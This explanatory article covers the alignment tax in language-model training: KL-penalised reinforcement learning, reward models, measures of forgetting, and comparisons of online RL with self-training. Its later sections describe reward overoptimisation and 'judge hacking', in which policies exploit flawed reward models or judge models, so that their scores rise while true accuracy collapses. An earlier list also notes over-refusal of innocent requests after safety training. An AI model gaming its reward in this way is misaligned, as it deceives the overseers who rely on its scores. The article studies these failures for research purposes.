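# The alignment tax: what optimising a reward model costs on other metrics, and how online reinforcement learning and self-training compare

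## What is the alignment tax?

The alignment tax is the ability a language model loses in other respects when its developers train it to behave more as people want. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a German-to-English translation model. The training was meant to raise the model's average score from an automatic scoring system, which went from 70.9 to 71.6 out of 100. But the model's BLEU score, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one, fell by nearly 8 points.

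### Two senses of the term

The term is older than that experiment and originally had a wider meaning. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, its first recorded use is in a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and used "tax" for "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list in the EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* includes a 2017 text by Yudkowsky on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, whose title describes the cost as time rather than lower benchmark scores.

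This broad sense covers all the extra resources and lost performance that come with making a system aligned. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post of slides from an EA Global talk, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". LessWrong's page *alignment tax* lists more developer time, more computation, or worse performance. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. For taxes in between, Christiano saw two responses. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

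The narrow sense came in with the first large experiments on human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), including Christiano, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions and named the result InstructGPT. The new model did worse than GPT-3 on several public test sets, which the paper calls "an example of an 'alignment tax'". That wording treats lower test scores as one example of a general cost, but later papers mostly use the term only for this kind of loss in performance. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines the tax as the forgetting of abilities from earlier training. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines it in nearly the same way, as worse performance on other language tasks when people like the outputs better.

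The same model can have a different alignment tax in each sense. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one such unit is a million billion operations a second for a day). Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT needed another 4.9 for its supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, which together add a little under 2%. The broad sense of the tax includes this extra computation and the wages of the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers, while the narrow sense excludes both.

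From here on the term has its narrow sense. Write π₀ for the model before training and π for the model after it, M for some measure of performance that the training does not optimise (a held-out metric), and R for the average reward. Then

tax = M(π₀) − M(π), at a reward gain of R(π) − R(π₀).

A positive tax is a loss on the other metric. In the translation example, the tax is nearly 8 BLEU points at a reward gain of 0.7. The tax has to be reported with the reward gain, because a model that training leaves unchanged has no tax but also no reward gain. The tax can also be negative. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found this in their larger models and called it an "alignment bonus".

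The measured tax depends on the choice of π₀. Ouyang and colleagues report losses relative to pretrained GPT-3, while Lin and colleagues measure them from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. If learning to follow instructions reduces reading comprehension, for example, that loss counts toward the tax only with the pretrained baseline.

Use of the term is still spreading. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the tax with a multi-turn dialogue, including a logic puzzle about parking spaces, that a model catering to human preferences handles worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) applies its method to translation between Tibetan and Chinese. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) studies what happens to a model's other values when developers strengthen one value. Across four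 models, it finds that interventions with similar gains on the target value can shift the remaining values in very different ways. This trade-off is within alignment, so a model could show it without losing any skill.

### Why a tax would matter

The alignment tax matters in practice because it could discourage adoption of alignment techniques. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a tax gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable, and that a technique with a high tax might never come into use. Such a technique would then do little good, even if it worked perfectly in the laboratory.

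How much this matters depends on whether users want the lost ability. Public test sets mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models at the time, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On prompts from customers, human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. A customer will probably take the aligned model and put up with a few lost points on a reading test. Bai and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. That seems right for chat assistants, but it is less reassuring for a user whose one task got worse, and a developer cannot know in advance which task that will be.

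### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Seen like this, as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, the model is a "policy", a word from reinforcement learning.

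Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. The model gets most of its abilities this way, including translation, arithmetic, factual knowledge and a feel for style. But learning to continue web pages also makes it an awkward assistant. A web page that opens with a question may continue with more questions, so a pretrained model may respond to a user's question with more questions instead of an answer.

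Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on examples of what the developers want. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote good answers, and the training set came to about 13,000 prompts. The loss that training drives down is the negative log-likelihood of the example outputs,

L = −E[ log π(y | x) ], averaged over the example pairs (x, y),

so each step makes the examples more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on who or what wrote y. The same loss therefore works on outputs that the model itself produced, and self-training relies on exactly that.

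### Fitting a reward model to human choices

Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose one. A reward model turns such comparisons into a number. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a score r(x, y), and its developers fit it so that the outputs people prefer get higher scores. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. For two outputs a and b to the same prompt,

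P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices people made, by minimising −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine outputs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

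The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted choice the same. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a gain of 3 on one reward model is not comparable with a gain of 3 on another.

A reward model is also a fairly rough estimate. To test how well such models generalise, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices by people in those groups and 69.6% of the choices by people in the group left out. Much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But some of it is model error, and a policy in training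 can drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates. If training pushes too far in that direction, the result is reward overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The usual guard against this is to keep the trained policy close to the starting one. That calls for a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

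KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability before, taken over outputs sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting policy gives each half the time. If a trained policy gives A 90% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The KL divergence of the starting policy from the trained one is about 0.51. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two policies.

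Training now aims at high reward minus a charge for moving away:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π.

The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the starting policy, π₀. Ouyang and colleagues use this objective in the basic version of their method, with the SFT model as π₀, to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. The best policy can be written exactly. It multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely, and A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The best policy gives A 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Ideally, then, such training only reweights what the model could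 already produce, though real training only approximates this result.

This objective does not include the held-out metric M. The KL term keeps the policy near its starting point, but only on average over the training prompts. If those prompts are customers' requests for emails and stories, the model's responses to them may barely change while its French translations change a good deal, because the same weights produce both. The change in translation affects neither the penalty nor the reward, so M could get worse, which would be a tax, or could equally improve, which would be a bonus.

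The two main ways to increase a policy's reward are online reinforcement learning (online RL) and self-training. Online RL samples new outputs from the current policy at every update and makes the high-reward ones more probable. In self-training, the model generates a large batch of outputs and is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones, in one or more rounds. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) can refer to either method. Lin and colleagues, for example, use it in their title but ran their main experiments with a form of self-training. Gulcehre and colleagues distinguished the two methods and concluded that self-training has the lower alignment tax, because BLEU fell with online RL but not with self-training.

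## How is the tax measured while the reward rises?

A single before-and-after comparison, such as the translation model's 8-point fall in BLEU at a reward gain of 0.7, measures the tax at only one point in training. Stopping earlier could have produced a different gain and a different tax. Researchers therefore score the model repeatedly during training to see how the gain and the tax change together.

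### From checkpoints to a curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the starting model, π₀.
2. Choose the held-out metrics before training starts.
3. Save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at regular intervals during training.
4. Score π₀ and every checkpoint on each held-out metric, and on the reward for prompts that the training did not use. Keep the test prompts and scoring rules the same throughout.
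5. Plot the held-out score against the reward, with one point per checkpoint.

Each run is a curve that starts at π₀ and moves right as the reward rises. The tax at a checkpoint is how far the curve has fallen below its starting height.

Lin and colleagues plotted curves like this for OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, while training it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They measured held-out performance on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense accuracy first rose and then fell.

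A curve shows losses only on the metrics someone chose to plot. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other two tasks as well as on mathematics problems and two sets of safety prompts. They included the safety prompts because fine-tuning often erodes a model's safety behaviour, even when the new task is unrelated to safety.

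Their formulas turn these scores into two numbers. Write A(π, task) for a model's accuracy on a task, and π_T for the model after T updates. Then

gain = A(π_T, target task) − A(π₀, target task)

drop = (1/n) · Σⱼ [ A(π₀, taskⱼ) − A(π_T, taskⱼ) ], over the n non-target tasks.

The reward in these experiments is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so accuracy on the target task equals average reward. The gain is therefore the increase in average reward, and the drop is the alignment tax averaged over n held-out metrics. With a learned reward model, the average score replaces target accuracy, although that score can also rise through overoptimisation.

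### The choice of baseline

Both formulas subtract from π₀'s score, and for Lin and colleagues π₀ is the instruction-tuned model. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead define the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score after safety training. But their results tables use instruction-tuned models as the baseline, so the reported numbers measure a different drop from the one they define.

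The two baselines can give very different taxes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on mathematics and fell by about 11 on a "culture" category made up of tests on sports and film recommendations. Suppose safety training then lowered both scores by 5 points. The tax would be 5 points in each category relative to the instruction-tuned model. Relative to the pretrained model, mathematics would show a gain of about 10 points and culture a tax of about 16.

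A developer choosing a method for the last stage of training wants to measure the tax against the instruction-tuned model, while someone asking whether the finished product knows less than the raw model wants to measure it against the pretrained one. If two methods start from the same model, the choice of baseline doesn't affect their ranking, because changing it adds the same amount to both taxes. The ranking is affected when the methods start from different models and each tax is measured relative to its own starting point.

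### Comparing methods at equal reward

Two methods rarely stop at the same reward, so their final taxes are hard to compare. In the following invented example, runs A and B start from the same model, which has a reward of 60 and a held-out score of 65.

| Reward | Held-out score, run A | Held-out score, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (start) | 65 | 65 |
| 70 | 64 | 63 |
| 75 | 61 (interpolated) | 62 |
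| 80 | 58 | not reached |

B ends training with a lower tax than A, 3 against 7, but A has gained more reward, 20 points against 15. At a reward of 70, A has lost 1 point and B has lost 2. A has no checkpoint at 75, but a straight line between its checkpoints at 70 and 80 gives an estimate of 61, a loss of 4 points compared with B's 3. So A has the lower tax for a developer who needs a reward of 70, and B for one who needs 75.

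Dividing the tax by the reward gain doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio hides the bend in A's curve. The ratio is 0.35 for A and 0.2 for B, which suggests that B has the lower tax at every level of reward. But A's tax is 0.1 per point for its first ten points of reward and 0.6 per point for the next ten.

The interpolated score of 61 for A at a reward of 75 is an estimate. If A's held-out score had stayed at 64 until a reward of 78 and then collapsed, A would be ahead at 75 as well. Saving more checkpoints would let us measure A's score near 75 directly. We can't tell from the table what B would lose at a reward of 80, and extending its line that far would be a guess.

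The Pareto frontier is a more general way to compare many models. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both reward and held-out score and better on at least one. In the example, the frontier consists of the starting model, A's checkpoints at rewards of 70 and 80, and B's checkpoint at 75. B's checkpoint at 70 is not on it, because A has a higher held-out score at the same reward.

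*Value Alignment Tax* compares SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Both were used to make a small Qwen model favour power less as a value. The paper plots the gain on that target against a "tax" for six checkpoints from each run. Here, the tax measures how closely the shifts in ten values correlate with one another across scenarios. It counts shifts for the better as well as for the worse, so it doesn't measure a drop in a score.

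The DPO run's gain fell from 0.120 at its second checkpoint to 0.109 at its last, while its tax rose from 0.126 to 0.158. The final model, which most people would keep by default, was therefore worse on both measures. The SFT run never gained more than 0.029, so its tax cannot be compared with DPO's at a gain of 0.1. DPO had the higher gain, although the paper's discussion describes SFT as the method that did. The frontier may be partly noise, because the same tax measure had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in the paper's prompting experiments, which is larger than many of the gaps between checkpoints.

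### One run is not one method

A curve from a single run shows a method with only one set of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and the number of passes over the data. Changing these settings can change the tax as much as switching methods.

Chen and colleagues compared learning rates in one round of self-training on the starting model's correct answers. High accuracy on the target task typically required a learning rate of 0.0001, which often came with severe forgetting. At a tenth of that rate, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. If another method were compared with only one of these runs, self-training would appear either to forget a lot or to learn very little.

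In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with SFT and with online RL, varying the hyperparameters. For each new task, they plotted accuracy on that task against performance on a set of unrelated benchmarks, then compared the two methods' Pareto frontiers. Each frontier shows the best benchmark performance a method achieved at each level of new-task accuracy, so a poor choice of learning rate affects the comparison much less.

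Frontiers are also useful for judging remedies. Lin and colleagues found that the methods they tried for reducing the tax also reduced the reward. Stopping training earlier has the same two effects, so a remedy is worth using only if it gives a higher held-out score than early stopping at the same reward.

Comparing two methods by their frontiers is fair only if both get similar effort. Researchers often know their own method well and run the competing one at its default settings. Even without that bias, a frontier includes only the best results, so a method with 50 runs has more chances of a lucky result than a method with 5. Giving each method the same number of runs over similarly wide ranges of settings removes most of this advantage. Luck still inflates the best results, and researchers can check for it by scoring the selected models again on new test questions.

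### Counting question by question

Even at equal reward, an accuracy score can hide much of what a model has forgotten. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test before and after training, and ten answers change from right to wrong while nine change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 19 answers have changed.

Harmon and colleagues argue that such changes should not cancel out. Learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the two kinds of change separately:

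F = share of questions answered correctly before training and wrongly after it

BT = share of questions answered wrongly before training and correctly after it

The tax in accuracy is forgetting (F) minus backward transfer (BT), so it can be zero even when both are large.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B was trained on 256 medical exam questions and then tested on 512 questions from each of four other tasks. Averaged over the four tasks and two training runs, 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points and there was no tax by the usual measure.

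A model can also forget how to solve some problems in the task it is learning. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracks a vision-language model during training with GRPO, an online RL algorithm. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. A model can therefore still be learning and forgetting at similar rates when its reward curve is flat.

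### Correcting for guesses

Some answers change even when the model's knowledge doesn't. If two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on 25% of them. Most knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the changes that guessing would cause.

They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random guess misses with probability (k − 1)/k, so there is on average one lucky right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. If a₀ is accuracy before training and a₁ is accuracy after it, the share of lucky answers before training is (1 − a₀)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives

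F_chance = (1 − a₀) · (1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

F_true = F − F_chance, or 0 if that is negative.

For example, suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answers become right. Raw forgetting is then 10%. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 20%/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this case, but their formula yields 8%.) The correction for backward transfer is the same product, so the net change in accuracy stays the same unless a count would fall below zero and is set to zero instead.

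The correction is too small if a model guesses on the same questions both times, because it uses the overall error rate after training, which is much lower than the error rate on guessed questions. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on four-option questions and training leaves it unchanged. On the same assumptions, it guesses on 26.7% of questions and gets a quarter of those right. If it guesses afresh on the second test, three-quarters of these lucky answers will turn wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The correction subtracts only 1.3%, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 3.7% of the test.

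Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, which makes the error smaller. After the correction, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it. A simple control would be to test the starting model twice and count the answers that change.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer the same question correctly on most attempts but not all. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* counts a problem as mastered when every attempt is correct. Of 1,275 later checks on mastered problems, 269 (about 21%) had both right and wrong attempts. With only one attempt per check, chance would have determined whether these problems looked remembered or forgotten.

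### How much turnover there is

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. The following results are corrected for guessing and averaged over all categories tested.

| Model | Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
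| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning training from a pretrained model | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| s1.1 32B | reasoning training on little data, from an instruction-tuned model | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | reasoning training on much data, from an instruction-tuned model | 17.7% | 6.7% |

They conclude that forgetting is mostly low to moderate, and well below what earlier research on training models on one task after another suggested. Larger models tend to forget less. Among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the share of lost answers falls from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. Instruction tuning and reasoning training mostly improve mathematics, while the losses are heaviest in the culture and knowledge categories. Training on a small dataset produces little gain or loss. Results with large datasets vary widely,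 and no single factor explains them, although a broad mix of training data seems to help. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Some of the lost answers reflect a change in how a model responds to a particular prompt. The Nemotron models sometimes put their answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss it. The Qwen2.5-Coder models showed much more forgetting when the prompt had no examples than when it included a few worked questions. Harmon and colleagues say that their measure does not necessarily indicate lost knowledge.

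These results also can't show how online RL and self-training compare. The models are mostly public releases that differ in data and developer as well as training method, and they are compared between the start and end of training rather than at equal reward. Harmon and colleagues also group RL and SFT together for reasoning models because they saw similar forgetting with both.

### Averages that hide losses

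An average over tasks can hide losses, just as an average over questions can. If a model falls by 12 points on one task and rises by 3 on each of four others, the average change is zero. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gained slightly more correct answers than it lost overall, but in the culture category it lost 25.3% and gained only 3.9%. Mathematics offset much of this, with 7.3% lost and 19.3% gained.

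The problem gets worse when an average mixes the target with the held-out metrics. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data, using SFT followed by DPO, and report an "average gain" of 33.98% over ten tests. The four safety tests improved, but the other six got worse. The score for following instructions, for instance, fell from 64.3 to 51.9.

The average is positive because it averages percentage changes, and one safety score rose 311%, from 16.0 to 65.8. That test alone accounts for about 31 of the 34 points. Percentage changes can also exaggerate losses. Accuracy on a hard factual test fell from 3.33% to 0.53%, a loss of 2.8 points but a relative fall of 84%. With the drop formula, the average loss on the six non-safety tests is 5.1 points. Sun and colleagues warn readers to judge by the individual scores, which their table lists.

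### Differences between seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different models. If the taxes of those models differ by 2 points, a 1-point difference between two methods with one run each is weak evidence that one has a lower tax.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) trained Mistral-7B and two other 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of the setting β. It then measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer over a wrong one on small sets of test items, with a positive score meaning that the model favoured the right answer. Near certain values of β, Mistral's logic score was positive with one seed and negative with another. At β = 0.006, the standard deviation over five seeds was about 0.13.

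That is large compared with the differences between settings. In the main series of runs, Mistral's logic scores at β = 0.006, 0.008, 0.009 and 0.010 were −0.23, +0.16, −0.06 and +0.04. Pollanen interprets the rise above zero as a sharp transition in the model's abilities. Some of the variation could equally be seed noise, especially since the logic score is an average of only three items. At β = 0.010, the average was positive even though the model favoured the wrong answer on two of the three.

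The seed affects some models far less than others. At β = 0.006, the variance of Mistral's logic score was 27 times that of LLaMA-2-7B, so an error bar from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each combination of model, task and method, with no spread over seeds. Seed noise could easily explain a 1-point gap between two methods, though probably not a 30-point gap.

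The test also adds uncertainty. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so A's one-point lead at a reward of 70 could be luck. When both models answer the same questions, the per-question counts give a better estimate of the difference. In the example with 10 answers lost and 9 gained, if each of the 19 changes was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the net result would vary by about √19, or 4.4 questions, by chance. A net loss of one question in 100 is therefore no evidence of a tax, but a net loss of ten questions in 1,000, with only 20 changes, would be fairly good evidence of one.

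## When another score falls, what has been lost?

A held-out score can fall by more than chance explains for four different reasons, each with its own remedy:

1. The policy exploits errors in the reward model (reward overoptimisation), so quality falls on the very task the training was meant to improve.
2. The model forgets an ability unrelated to the reward, such as translation after training on polite conversation.
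3. Two goals conflict. A model that learns to refuse more dangerous requests may also refuse more innocent ones.
4. The ability is still there, but refusals, a new answer format or longer answers hide it from the test.

A reader can rarely tell from the score alone which of these has happened. In Gulcehre and colleagues' translation experiment, for example, BLEU may have fallen because the translations were worse, or because they were good but worded differently from the human reference.

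### Gold and proxy rewards

To catch a policy exploiting its reward model, researchers need another measure of quality. They could use human judgement, but tracking it through a whole training run takes a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, whose scores they treated as true by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

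They optimised either with online RL, using PPO mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs from the policy for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

For both methods, they expressed the gold reward as a function of d = √KL(π ‖ π₀). When a policy changes only a little, its KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

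best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

online RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

The best-of-n formula gives a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The RL formula gives a curve that peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The RL formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Between the peak and the return to zero, the policy is getting worse but is still better than π₀, so its tax on the gold score stays negative until the curve crosses zero.

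### How much KL each method spends

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below it. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has the probability density n · u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n outputs, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural).

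The KL rises slowly with n, from 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 to 10 nats at n = 60,000. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment at 60,000, so the formula predicted the later results well.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL expression is an upper bound, not the exact value. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, A and B, and the reward model prefers A. With n = 16, best-of-n returns B only if all 16 samples are B, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance. The true KL is then about 0.69 nats, well below the 1.84 that the expression gives, and it cannot exceed log 2 for any n. The expression is close to exact when each output is very improbable and n is modest, which is usually true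 of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no questions.

Online RL reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that KL may come from changes to the policy that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. RL had a larger gap between the two rewards early on but reached a higher gold peak. This is a good reason to compare online RL and self-training at equal reward rather than at equal KL.

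### Why the gold score turns down

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall.

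Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. A policy that follows this rule will eventually write answers that are too long, and the proxy will keep rewarding them.

Better proxies delayed the damage. Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. It worked like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

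### What later work confirms and revises

The rise and fall has appeared in other settings, but the exact formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula fits well, but a quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about equally well.

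Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the gold-model experiment over four rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model in each. After one round of PPO, the gold score of their 410-million-parameter policy dropped below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that point, although some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement had come by the third round. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's overoptimised version never got their average gold score above zero in the third and fourth rounds, so a newer reward model does not necessarily repair an overoptimised policy.

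Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL the policy may spend. Once K passes roughly log M, more KL brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Each additional nat of useful KL therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

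Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The results do rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. However, they used best-of-n and reweighted the starting model's samples rather than training policies, so the rule still needs a test with online RL.

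Mathematics offers a stricter check than a gold model, because the correct answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on grade-school problems, and rewarded solutions that another language model judged to be correct. The judge did not see the right answer. These are the results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, on problems held out from training:

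| Judge | Answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Answers correct, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for truly correct answers, accuracy after 150 steps was 32%, so the judges very probably caused the collapses to 9% and 2%. Some of the errors they accepted were hard to spot. In one problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution.

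These runs lack the initial rise that Gao and colleagues saw. None of the judges produced a detectable gain in accuracy, measured on each model's most probable answer. The judges already accepted many wrong answers before training began, so the policy could exploit them from the start.

### Scoring with a second model

Developers of a chat assistant usually have neither a gold model nor an answer key, but they can score the policy with a second model that isn't used to train it. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on each half. They trained policies against one, the train model, and evaluated them with the other, the test model.

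The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy higher scores than the test model did, and the gap widened. A widening gap is good evidence that the policy is exploiting quirks of one reward model. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that their scores are right, because both can make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. One of their test questions is about how US presidential elections work. One reply is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation with false details, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Their preference models strongly favoured the false explanation. A second model trained on the other half of the same data could easily make the same mistake.

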